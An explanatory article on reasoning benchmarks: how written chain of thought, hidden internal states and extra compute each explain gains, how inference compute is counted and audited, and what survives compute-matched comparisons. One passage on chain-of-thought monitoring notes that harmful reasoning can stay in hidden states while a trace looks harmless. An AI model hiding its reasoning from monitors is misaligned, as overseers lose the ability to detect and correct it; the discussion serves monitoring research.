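# Designing reasoning benchmarks that separate compute, written reasoning and internal states

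## What does a score on a reasoning benchmark mix together?

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems that take several steps to solve, such as school mathematics questions or logic puzzles. A language model's score is the share of problems it gets right. The same model can score very differently on the same problems depending on whether it answers at once or writes out intermediate steps first, and researchers still disagree about why writing out the steps helps.

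*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with an arithmetic problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples does it have? When the model answers directly, it gives 27. When it first writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, it correctly gives 9. The model is the same in both attempts, and only the prompt differs. Both prompts contain a solved example, but the example in the second prompt includes its working.

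The second answer and the higher score are compatible with several explanations. The model may have worked the problem out in the sentences it wrote. Writing them also took extra computation, which might have helped whatever their wording. The model might also have worked out the 9 internally and produced the sentences as a partial report.

### How writing changes the computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It produces each token in one forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a fixed stack of network layers and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token position. Together, these hidden states are called internal states. The visible text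 a model produces before its answer is called its written trace, or chain of thought (CoT).

A model that answers directly gets one pass through its layers before it must start its answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, pointed out that easy and hard problems then get the same number of layers, and they proposed letting the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, they trained models to write each column's digit and the carry before the sum. On evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion parameters went from 8.8% correct to 20.1% when the examples in its prompt showed the working. Two of their reasons for expecting an improvement still shape how researchers discuss the subject. Each written token brings another forward pass, so the computation can grow with the problem. Each written result also stays in the text, where the model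 can read it on later passes, so it need not hold everything in its hidden states.

In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a layer can use the hidden states of lower layers, at its own position and at earlier ones, but never those of higher layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the written trace as the only way for information to get from a later layer back to an earlier one. The top of the network turns a result into a token, which is then fed in at the bottom. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers, the first token of a direct answer can rest on a chain of at most 60 serial steps, which each use the result of the one before, unlike parallel steps, which can run at the same time. After a 30-token trace, the longest chain behind the first answer token is 31 × 60, or 1,860 steps, although only one token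 is passed back at each return to the bottom.

Each token in a reasoning trace leaves behind hidden states as well as text, and the upper layers at later positions can use those states directly. So a token with no useful meaning might still give the network room for computation, and a meaningful one may matter more for what the network has stored at its position than for what a person reads in it. How long a calculation can run without appearing as text depends on the model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this, roughly the longest path through a model's computation that avoids any readable bottleneck. Across models with public weights, the measure correlates strongly with the number of layers.

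Early experimenters got their traces by prompting. Developers of reasoning models instead train the model to write at length before it answers or acts, largely through reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers. As Korbak and colleagues note, the reward shapes the trace only indirectly, through the answer it leads to, and nobody has to grade the trace as an explanation. With such models the evaluator can often choose how much writing to allow, which is called the thinking or reasoning budget. This budget is one part of inference compute, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes using that compute serially, on one long attempt, from using it in parallel, on several shorter ones.

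### What the early experiments left open

Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples into the prompt and tested several models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples. They added the words "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same problems. Majority voting, or sampling many traces and taking the most common answer, raised PaLM's score further, from 56.9% to 74.4%, in a result from other researchers that Kojima and colleagues list for comparison.

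The gains were concentrated on multi-step problems. On the easiest problems in another test set, which need a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a written trace, and most models below 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote one. A problem with more steps calls for more writing, more serial computation and more intermediate results inside the network, so the pattern would look much the same whichever of these produced the gains.

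In one control for this problem, Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer. Google's LaMDA then scored 6.1% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% with no reasoning and 14.3% with the reasoning first. This counts against the idea that the worked examples help only by calling up relevant knowledge. It doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the extra computation, because reasoning written after the answer can't contribute either one to it. To separate them, Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, an early version of the filler-token test, and found no gain.

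### Three factors that move together

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, a position paper of April 2026, gave the problem its clearest formulation by separating three factors:

- **S** is the content of the written trace: what the intermediate text means, for example that 3 apples remain after lunch.
- **Z** is the task-relevant path of internal states: the succession of hidden states that carries intermediate results and commitments towards an answer. Hidden activity with no bearing on the task does not count.
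- **B** is generic compute: extra budget for further steps, search, sampling or looping, in whatever form the model spends it.

"Generic" compute is a better name for B than Wang's "serial" compute, because the definition includes sampling, which can run in parallel. Z is the hardest of the three to picture, but arithmetic offers an example. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers internally along a kind of helix, and that this structure plays a causal part in addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices to produce the helix for the sum. A model that can do this could subtract 20 from 23 without writing anything.

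The table shows which factors change under five common methods. Filler tokens are dots, counting numbers or other tokens that are the same for every question. In latent reasoning, a model carries intermediate results forward as hidden states without turning them into words.

| Method | Compared with | S: content of the trace | Z: path of internal states | B: generic compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
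| CoT prompting | Direct answer | A trace appears | Changes | Rises, serially |
| Majority voting over samples | One sampled trace | More traces of the same kind | More paths of the same kind | Rises, in parallel |
| Filler tokens | Direct answer | Stays empty | Can change | Rises, in parallel |
| Longer thinking budget | Shorter budget | Trace grows, often with new steps | Changes | Rises, mostly serially |
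| Latent reasoning | Ordinary written trace | Shrinks or disappears | Changes | Often changes too |

No row isolates a single factor. Filler tokens come closest to testing compute alone, but they add it in parallel. Because the tokens are fixed in advance, they can't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first, so they only imperfectly reproduce the compute that a real trace adds.

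Hidden states (Z) raise a deeper problem. The model produces every written token from them, and each token affects the answer only by changing later hidden states, so an experimenter cannot change the written reasoning (S) and leave all the hidden states as they were. The debate is about whether the model reaches its answer through the written words, and at which point an intervention affects that answer most. No one in the debate denies that hidden states are necessary.

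### Rival explanations of the gain

Wang's H2 is the view that the content of the trace is responsible for the gain. If H2 is right, editing the text should be the most effective way to change the answer. For example, if the apple trace is changed to read 23 − 20 = 5, the model should answer 11. Text of the same length without the relevant content should not recover the gain, and signs that the model has settled on an answer should develop as the written steps progress.

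If generic compute explains most of the gain (H0), the sentences about apples help mainly by giving the model more computation. Neutral tokens, extra samples or another procedure that uses the same amount of compute should then lead the model to 9 about as often as the written working does. This is the field's null hypothesis, and it is useful because anyone who credits a particular kind of reasoning has to show that using the same compute another way would have helped less.

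On the internal-state view (H1), the model reasons mainly in its hidden states, and the trace shows only part of that process. A probe (a small classifier trained to read information from hidden states) might then detect the 9 before the model writes any working. Overwriting the relevant states should change the answer even where the trace is incomplete, misleading or absent. Extra compute also helps on this view, because it allows more internal processing before the model answers.

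That overlap makes the views hard to tell apart. A gain from a longer thinking budget fits all of them. If editing the trace changes the answer, that fits H2 best, but H1 also allows for it, because the model reads its own text, which can disturb its internal states. Wang therefore treats a result as decisive only if the hypotheses predict different outcomes and the budgets are equal or at least accounted for. After reviewing earlier work and running experiments under a common budget, Wang favours internal states as the default assumption, with exceptions for some kinds of task.

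*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the source of the improvement from chain-of-thought as contested and compares two explanations, the meaning of the intermediate steps and the computation that extra tokens allow. This two-way comparison is easier to run, but it doesn't treat internal states (Z) as a separate factor. If meaningful text beats filler of the same length, the meaning mattered somehow, but the result doesn't show whether the model followed the written steps or the text merely prompted a separate internal calculation.

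### What a wrong attribution costs

Extra compute alone can raise a benchmark score. A developer who credits that gain to a clever prompt or an added module will keep paying for the module on every query. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a case of this in web agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on websites. Modules that store memories or skills can make an agent look stronger by giving it more compute. On the WebArena benchmark, a plain agent with a similar budget for additional actions had the best average success rate with all three underlying models.

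A mistake about the trace is more serious when safety depends on reading it. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring traces for signs of intended misbehaviour, while stressing that traces are incomplete. Their case is strongest for tasks that need more serial steps than the network can perform without writing, because some of the information must then pass through the text. On easier tasks, the model may write out steps it doesn't need, and harmful reasoning can stay in the hidden states while the trace looks harmless. The apple problem needs only two small operations, so it is presumably one of these easier tasks for a current model. A sensible trace also doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues examined 50 traces that ended in right answers and found nearly all of them logically sound, yet they still regarded the computation behind a model's answer as an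 open question.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks a capability when the test stopped too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 post on testing agents, gives the example of The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. On a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI estimated the length of task that one recent model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours at 50 million.

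A small reasoning budget lowers some models' scores more than others', so it can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tested two models at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points between the lowest setting and the highest, while GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points of each other across all three. GPT-5.4 scored higher at every setting, but a change as large as Gemini's could easily alter its rank against other models. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance as a function of inference compute and comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

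## How is inference compute counted, and how can reported token use be checked?

To compare two methods at the same budget, an evaluator must choose a unit for the budget. Most choose the token, because providers report token counts and bill by them. Token counts work reasonably well when one model answers the same questions in two ways. They work less well when the methods differ in prompt length, draw several samples or call other programs, and they can mislead badly in comparisons between different models.

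### One question in several units

In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini to add up the hours a person spent on after-work activities in a week: an hour of yoga, a cooking class nine times as long, half an hour of cheese tasting, a museum tour half as long as the cooking class, and two hours of errands. The correct total is 17 hours. Answering directly, the model wrote one sentence of 15 tokens and gave 12.5 hours. When told to think step by step, it wrote 258 tokens and got 17. When also told to use fewer than 50 tokens, it wrote 86 and still got 17.

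The ordinary trace used 17 times as many output tokens as the direct answer, and the short trace used about 6 times as many. But the model also has to process the prompt. If the question takes up 100 tokens, the totals are 115 for the direct answer, 358 for the ordinary trace and 186 for the short one, so the ordinary trace uses only about three times as many tokens as the direct answer. Adding 1,000 tokens of worked examples to the prompt reduces that ratio to about 1.2. Each ratio is correct for what it counts. Output token counts exclude the prompt, while total counts give prompt and output tokens equal weight, although a model can process prompt tokens in parallel and has to generate output tokens one at a time.

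In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared total tokens, price and the number of queries sent to the model, and preferred total tokens as the most complete measure. A query count is easy to plan in advance but doesn't account for length. In one of their set-ups, a three-round debate among six copies of a model takes 18 queries, while plain majority voting gets 20. Although these query budgets are nearly equal, the debate's token use climbs steeply because every copy rereads what the others wrote in earlier rounds.

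Their formula for price multiplies input tokens by one rate and output tokens by another. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the three answers about the after-work activities cost the equivalent of 160, 1,132 and 444 input tokens, and the ordinary trace is now about seven times as expensive as the direct answer. Price is what a user pays, and it puts models from different companies on one scale. But it also depends on discounts, profit margins and the date, which are unrelated to the amount of computing. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap answer, because the total also depends on how many tokens the model writes. *GPT-6 Astra*, a consultant's blog post (Prokopp, 2026), relays OpenAI's report that this model had a lower estimated cost per task in several evaluations despite its higher token prices, because it wrote fewer tokens.

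Arithmetic operations are a closer measure of the work the hardware does. The usual rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight the model uses. Many large models use only some of their weights on any given token. With 8 billion active parameters, a token takes about 16 billion operations and a 258-token trace about 4 trillion. Attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones, requires additional operations. In a standard transformer it adds roughly 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens for each new token, where the width is how many numbers a hidden state contains. If the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention takes as many operations as the weights once there are about 30,000 earlier tokens. Attention therefore adds little to the total for a school mathematics problem,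 but it can account for most of the operations in a long agent run.

Writing 1,000 tokens takes much longer than reading 1,000 because the hardware spends more time moving data, and operation counts don't include that time. Outsiders often can't calculate operation counts at all, because they don't know the model's size. OpenAI, for example, has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini. The rule also fails for models that loop their layers, because it is based on each token passing through the layers once.

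Users notice elapsed time, but it varies with the hardware, other users' traffic and the serving software. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, shortens the wait but adds operations. The same model can therefore take different amounts of time on the same question because of factors unrelated to its reasoning.

In the after-work example, the model wrote 86 tokens when the prompt set a limit of 50, and 157 when it asked for fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity", and they found it in a second model too. Because a limit in the prompt doesn't guarantee a short answer, experiments with a fixed budget should report only the tokens that the model actually used. A direct answer also involves extra computation. The model gave the 12.5 near the end of its sentence, after several forward passes to write the words before it.

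### Ten short samples or one long trace

None of the units so far measures how much of the computation is sequential. Suppose the same 8-billion-parameter model is given a 200-token prompt and can generate 1,000 reasoning tokens. It can write ten separate 100-token samples and take a vote, or one 1,000-token trace.

| Unit | Ten samples of 100 tokens | One trace of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
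| All tokens, if the samples share one reading of the prompt | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| All tokens, if each sample is a separate request | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Operations in the weights, with a shared prompt | 19 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Operations in attention, with a shared prompt | 0.14 trillion | 0.38 trillion |
| Reasoning tokens in the longest sequence | 100 | 1,000 |
| Layer steps behind the first answer token | 3,232 | 32,032 |

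With a shared prompt, the token totals are equal and the amount of arithmetic is nearly equal, but the serial length differs by a factor of ten. If a problem needs 300 steps in order and each takes at least one token, none of the ten samples is long enough to solve it, and voting can't join the first half of one sample to the second half of another. However, the samples can run at the same time, and they give a model that makes occasional slips ten chances to avoid them. The next section takes up the empirical question of how the two compare in accuracy at equal budgets. An evaluator who wants to know whether serial computation explains a gain can't treat these two arms as matched, so both the token total and the length of the longest sequence have to be recorded.

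### A ledger for methods that do more than write

Some methods spend compute on things other than tokens. An experimenter might alter hidden states during a run, have a second model check each answer, or let the model execute code. Wang, who separated the factors S, Z and B, puts all of this into one sum called the audited equivalent budget:

B_eq = α_dec·N_dec + α_kv·N_kv + α_hook·N_hook + α_ver·N_ver + α_tool·N_tool + α_br·N_br

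Each N is a count and each α is the weight that converts it into a common currency of basic operations. The counts are:

- N_dec, decoding steps, in which the model writes a token.
- N_kv, steps involving the key–value cache, where the software keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them.
- N_hook, hook operations. A hook is a piece of code that reads or changes hidden states in the middle of a forward pass.
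- N_ver, calls to a verifier, which is a model or program that judges candidate answers.
- N_tool, calls to outside tools such as a code interpreter.
- N_br, branch expansions, where a search opens another line of attempt.

Wang sets budget levels as multiples of the compute this ledger records for a direct answer. At each level, Wang uses a validation run to choose the best method based on written traces, the best based on internal states and the best based on extra compute, then compares the three once in the final test.

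The weights given to tokens and verifier calls can decide which method wins. Suppose the limit is 250 units and each written token counts as 1. One method writes a single trace of 240 tokens. Another writes three samples of 60 tokens and sends each to a verifier. If a verifier call counts as 10 units, the second method uses 180 + 30 = 210 and stays within the limit. If a call counts as 40, it uses 300 and has to drop a sample. If the second method does slightly better than the first with three samples but slightly worse with two, the weight of a verifier call determines which one wins. The margins in Wang are small enough that such a change could reverse them. In the six groups of tasks with a clear winner, the winner led the runner-up by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points.

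Some items have a fair weight in principle. If the verifier is a language model, its tokens can be weighted by the operations they require, but the rules must specify whether those tokens count as decoding steps or verifier calls, or they may be counted twice. There is no natural way to convert a second of code interpreter time into forward passes. The weight on hooks matters directly for Wang's main conclusion, because steering a model's internal states relies on hooks and appears to use less compute when they are given a lower weight.

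Wang gives no values for the six weights in the main text or appendices, and refers to code in the supplementary material. The winning methods include written plans and searches over several candidates, yet the ledger counts them as using only 1.25 to 2.25 times as much compute as a direct answer. In the after-work example, an ordinary trace took 17 times the output tokens of a direct answer. Long prompts, very short traces or the weights could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which. The ledger also adds serial and parallel steps together, so ten samples of 100 tokens have the same N_dec as one trace of 1,000. The two differ mainly in a branching term whose weight is unknown.

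A study can avoid most of these problems by publishing the raw counts. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether the ranking holds.

### When the provider does the counting

An evaluator can run a model whose weights are public and count everything. With most leading commercial models, the evaluator sends a question to a provider's server and gets back an answer and a usage record. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such record from OpenAI's o4-mini. It lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning that the user never saw. Counting only the visible answer would give 326 tokens, about a ninth of the total. OpenAI and Google both state, in documentation quoted in the paper, that they charge for these hidden tokens. The major providers offer at most a summary of the reasoning,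 and the length of a summary is a poor guide to the length of the original.

A compute-matched comparison therefore relies on a token count from a company that earns more when the count is higher. This doesn't show that the company cheats, but an evaluator should treat the count as the provider's claim, not as a measurement. Services that resell access to other companies' models call for more caution, because even an exact token count is of little use if the service has swapped the model. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) cites earlier audits of such services that found silent model substitution and bills that deviated by up to 62.8%. Other researchers had found 17 unofficial services of this kind used in 187 academic papers.

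Reasoning can also carry over from one call to the next. Prokopp describes encrypted reasoning tokens in OpenAI's documentation, which an application can keep and return with the following request. He also reports a test of GPT-6 Astra under two set-ups, run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. One set-up preserved the opaque reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. It used 49% fewer tokens in total on the 167 pairings of game and reasoning setting that both set-ups solved. The figure leaves out pairings that only one set-up solved, and because the two features changed together, the saving can't be attributed to preserved reasoning alone. Still, a choice in the surrounding software roughly halved the tokens the same model needed on the same games. Preserved reasoning also undermines experiments on the wording of a trace. Editing the visible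 text leaves the encrypted part unchanged, so if the answer stays the same, the edit may have missed the text that mattered.

### Tokenizers

Even when token use is reported accurately, the same count can represent different amounts of text, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The same paragraph can be 900 tokens for one model and 1,100 for another, so a cap of 1,000 tokens allows them different amounts of writing.

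A single model can also split the same string in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") while the provider reports four, doubling the bill for the same text. The researchers tested how much a provider could overcharge if it had to publish the model's token probabilities and report only splits that the model could plausibly have produced. On one small Llama model, the overcharge reached 11.2% when the sampling settings allowed almost any token, and 0.28% when they were stricter.

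Their remedy is to charge by the character, which removes the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens. But a provider's costs depend on the number of tokens, so its profit margin would vary from one answer to the next. Evaluators comparing models need both counts, because characters are better for comparing how much each model wrote and tokens are better for measuring how many forward passes each one made.

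### Methods for checking a count

Reported token use is easiest to check when the text is visible. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for an auditor who can see both the output and the model's probabilities for each next token. The auditor sends a prompt and receives a text with its reported tokens. From the probabilities, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this from the reported number to get the surplus, E. The auditor tracks the evidence with a running score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λE after each response, where λ sets how strongly each response counts.

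If the provider is honest, the surpluses average out to zero and the score does not tend to rise. It then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level at which the auditor raises the alarm. If the provider adds three tokens to every response and λ is 0.1, the score grows by a factor of about 1.3 with each response and passes 20 after 12 responses. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test detected the misreporting within about 70 responses. The test suits models with public weights, or cases where a regulator can demand access. It can't check reasoning that the provider keeps hidden.

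*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for checking hidden reasoning token counts with the provider's help. The provider uses software chosen by the auditor to turn every hidden token into a numerical fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, a structure whose single top value depends on every item in it, and gives the auditor that value as a commitment. The auditor requests a small selection of fingerprints and checks that they lead to the same top value, which ties the provider to a definite number of tokens without exposing the full text. Because a provider could still pad the trace with junk, the scheme also uses two small neural networks to check whether sampled tokens fit the surrounding passage and whether each passage is relevant to the answer.

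The better version of CoIn detected padding in 94.7% of cases on average when the padding was three times as long as the real trace, but in only 40.1% when forged tokens made up 10%. The relevance checks also misjudged some honest samples, about 12% for the passage-to-answer check and about 17% for the token-to-passage check. Sun and colleagues gave the passages that the passage-to-answer check had misjudged to a separate language model, which also misjudged 36.7% of the genuine ones. They suggest that some real reasoning steps may have nothing to do with the final answer. This is a weakness in an audit that treats relevance as a sign of honesty, and it also means that tokens the model really wrote may not have helped it reach the answer.

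PALACE, a method from Wang, Sun and colleagues, needs less from the provider. A small language model reads the question and the final answer, and predicts how many hidden tokens came between them. A reported count far above the prediction is suspicious. The provider must supply sample traces for training but does not have to answer queries during the audit. Prediction is difficult because two honest traces for the same question can differ greatly in length. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within 33% of the true number. In one setting, 63.81% of PALACE's predictions were correct, while the alternatives stayed below 50%. That may be accurate enough to expose large overcharging over thousands of bills, but it is far too coarse to certify that two arms of an experiment had the same budget, because Wang's lowest budget level was only 25% above a direct answer.

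A provider could also report its token counts correctly but make the model write more than it otherwise would. Chen and colleagues test for this by sending each question twice, the second time with an added instruction that encourages a longer reply. The instruction makes a normal service's replies much longer, but it has less effect if the service already lengthens them. On four models with public weights, the false-alarm rate stayed below 2%. The abstract gives 85.1% as the detection rate, but the introduction describes the same figure as an area-under-the-curve score, which is not the share of cases caught. The test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. False alarms at the measured rate would explain fewer than one of those, though a flag doesn't establish bad intent, because Chen and colleagues include any undisclosed change that lengthens output, even one meant to improve quality. Their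 test assumes that users can see every token they pay for, so it doesn't cover hidden reasoning. A flagged service is a problem for a benchmark whatever the provider's intent, because the service may be causing some of the token use attributed to the model.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that inflated counts can pass CoIn, PALACE and the running-score test because each relies on evidence the provider controls. Better verification would need an independent source of evidence, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that repeats it. Until commercial services offer such evidence, the firmest claims about compute will be those about models that evaluators can run themselves.

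### What an evaluation should disclose

Wang asks every study to state which of the three factors each condition is meant to change and how it matched compute across conditions. For readers to recount the budget themselves, a report also needs the following:

- The exact model version, the company that served it, the dates of the runs and the reasoning setting.
- The budget the evaluator requested, the hard cap if there was one, and the tokens the model actually used, with their spread across questions as well as the average.
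- Separate counts for prompt, visible output and hidden reasoning, and who did the counting. If the number comes from a provider, the report should say so and name any audit.
- The number of samples, branches and rounds, the rule for choosing the final answer, and the longest sequence of tokens behind it.
- The tokenizer, plus the length in characters wherever different models are compared.
- Active parameters, layers and any looping, where these are public, with the formula behind any estimate of operations.
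- Raw counts of verifier calls, tool calls and interventions on hidden states. If the study adds them into one figure, it should print the weights and show whether the ranking survives other plausible values.
- What passed from one call to the next, whether as full text, as a summary or in encrypted form, and whether the software compressed earlier text.
- Costs that fall outside the individual question. Han and colleagues, for instance, spent about 354 minutes on one graphics processor searching for suitable token limits for 7,473 training questions, which no per-question count would include.
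- How many runs hit the cap, failed or had to be repeated, and how the evaluator scored them.

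## What remains of a claimed gain when every method gets the same budget?

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyses a test of this method by Choi and colleagues that covers 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, a single run scored 67.0% and a debate among five copies scored 71.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. A majority vote over the five copies' first answers scored 74.7%. The whole gain therefore came from having five answers instead of one, and the debate then lowered the score by about three points.

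This conclusion holds even though the budgets were unequal. The vote uses only the first stage of the debate, so it must use fewer resources, and it still scores higher, which is enough to show that the debating didn't help. A method can be credited with a gain only if the baseline it beats used at least as many resources. Otherwise, the gain could come from either the method or the extra resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this rule separately to six resources (reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, samples and tool calls) and wants evaluators to declare, before seeing any scores, which ones they are matching.

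The same paper audits nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single greedy run, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared once the baseline could draw several samples. It remained in the other 70, but under the rule, it can be attributed to communication between the agents only where the sampled baseline used at least as large a budget as the multi-agent system.

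### Ways to equalise a budget

The simplest way to give every method the same budget is a hard cap, which stops the model after, say, 600 tokens. Suppose one method usually needs 400 tokens and another needs 900. The first finishes, but the cap cuts the second off before it answers, and the grader marks it wrong however good its reasoning was. A cap also sets only an upper limit, so the comparison is still unequal if one method uses 200 tokens and the other uses all 600.

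Budget forcing avoids the missing answers. When a trace reaches the limit, the evaluator's software closes the reasoning and inserts words such as "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer from what it has written so far. This still disadvantages a model whose training led it to explore first and settle on an answer late. The software can also make a model continue by removing its end-of-reasoning marker and adding a word such as "Wait". The two methods being compared then use the same number of tokens, but some of those tokens may be repetition, and a model that has to continue may abandon a correct answer.

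Matching the number of samples or calls leaves out the extra text that debating agents read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that cost as many tokens as one debate with K agents and T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

Here r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the calls, and the second accounts for the tokens each agent reads in the other agents' messages from the previous round. With six agents, three rounds and r at one half, k is 18 + 30, or 48. An evaluator who matches the debate's 18 calls with 18 samples gives the vote well under half of the debate's tokens.

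The most informative option is to run every method at many budgets and plot accuracy against budget, which shows where the curves cross. This takes many more runs and can still favour one method over another. A method whose prompts and number of rounds were tuned at 10,000 tokens may look worse than it should at 1,000. Picking each method's best setting on the test questions creates a different bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Choosing the settings on separate questions avoids this.

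### Majority voting as the baseline to beat

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued for such curves at a time when researchers were proposing elaborate prompting strategies and rarely gave their baselines the same budget. The paper tested seven strategies with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on five datasets of mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that combine several facts. The simplest strategy was majority voting, also called self-consistency. The main comparison allowed at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question and compared voting with debate and with Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own attempt and tries again.

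Voting beat both on four of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA, which has questions that require several facts. For the first six queries, a six-agent debate and a vote are the same procedure, so their scores are the same. After that, the debate enters its second round, and its score rises more slowly than the vote's.

The researchers trace this to a loss of diversity. They measured the variety of answers in each round and found that it shrank as the debate went on, so a wrong answer that persuades several agents can crowd out a right one. Independent samples don't influence each other. If there are only two possible answers, a majority of 15 samples is right about 79% of the time when the model picks the right answer 60% of the time, but only about 21% of the time when the model picks it 40% of the time. More samples therefore help on questions the model usually gets right and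 hurt on the others, and the average over a dataset eventually levels off.

Tree of Thoughts was the clearest exception. In this strategy, the model proposes partial solutions, judges them, and continues only from the promising ones. On Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, it beat the other strategies by a wide margin with GPT-4, even after the researchers accounted for its large budget. The others had levelled off early, so extra samples couldn't have closed the gap. But Tree of Thoughts depends on the model judging partial solutions well, and with GPT-3.5 it did considerably worse than voting.

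A verifier can pick out a right answer that only a few samples contain, which a vote can't do, but checking also uses tokens. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with verification on MATH, a set of school competition problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It measured the compute for S solutions with V checks each as S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution.

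With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Earlier work had presented comparisons of this kind as a sign of efficiency. But if each check takes twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2), a checked solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, and four checked solutions take slightly more than 256 votes. At equal compute, voting was better at low budgets. The verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. It was more useful on the hardest problems, where its relative improvement reached 30%.

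These multiples are approximate. Singhi and colleagues set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution. Their formula counts only written tokens, although a verifier also has to read each solution. Checks that stopped early would make the actual compute lower than the formula gives, and the reading would make it higher, but neither is likely to cancel a factor of 128.

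### One agent against several

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matched only the tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. It compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The table gives average accuracy across four models and both question sets. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps for successive agents. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

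| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The comparison with the ensemble is similar to comparing one long trace with several short ones. At 1,000 tokens, the single long trace was 8.5 points ahead, but at 10,000, where each agent in the ensemble had enough tokens to finish, the difference almost disappeared. At 100 tokens, according to Tran and Kiela, no system produced useful reasoning. Debate and the sequential design may lead at that budget because they write more messages outside their thinking, which the limit didn't cover.

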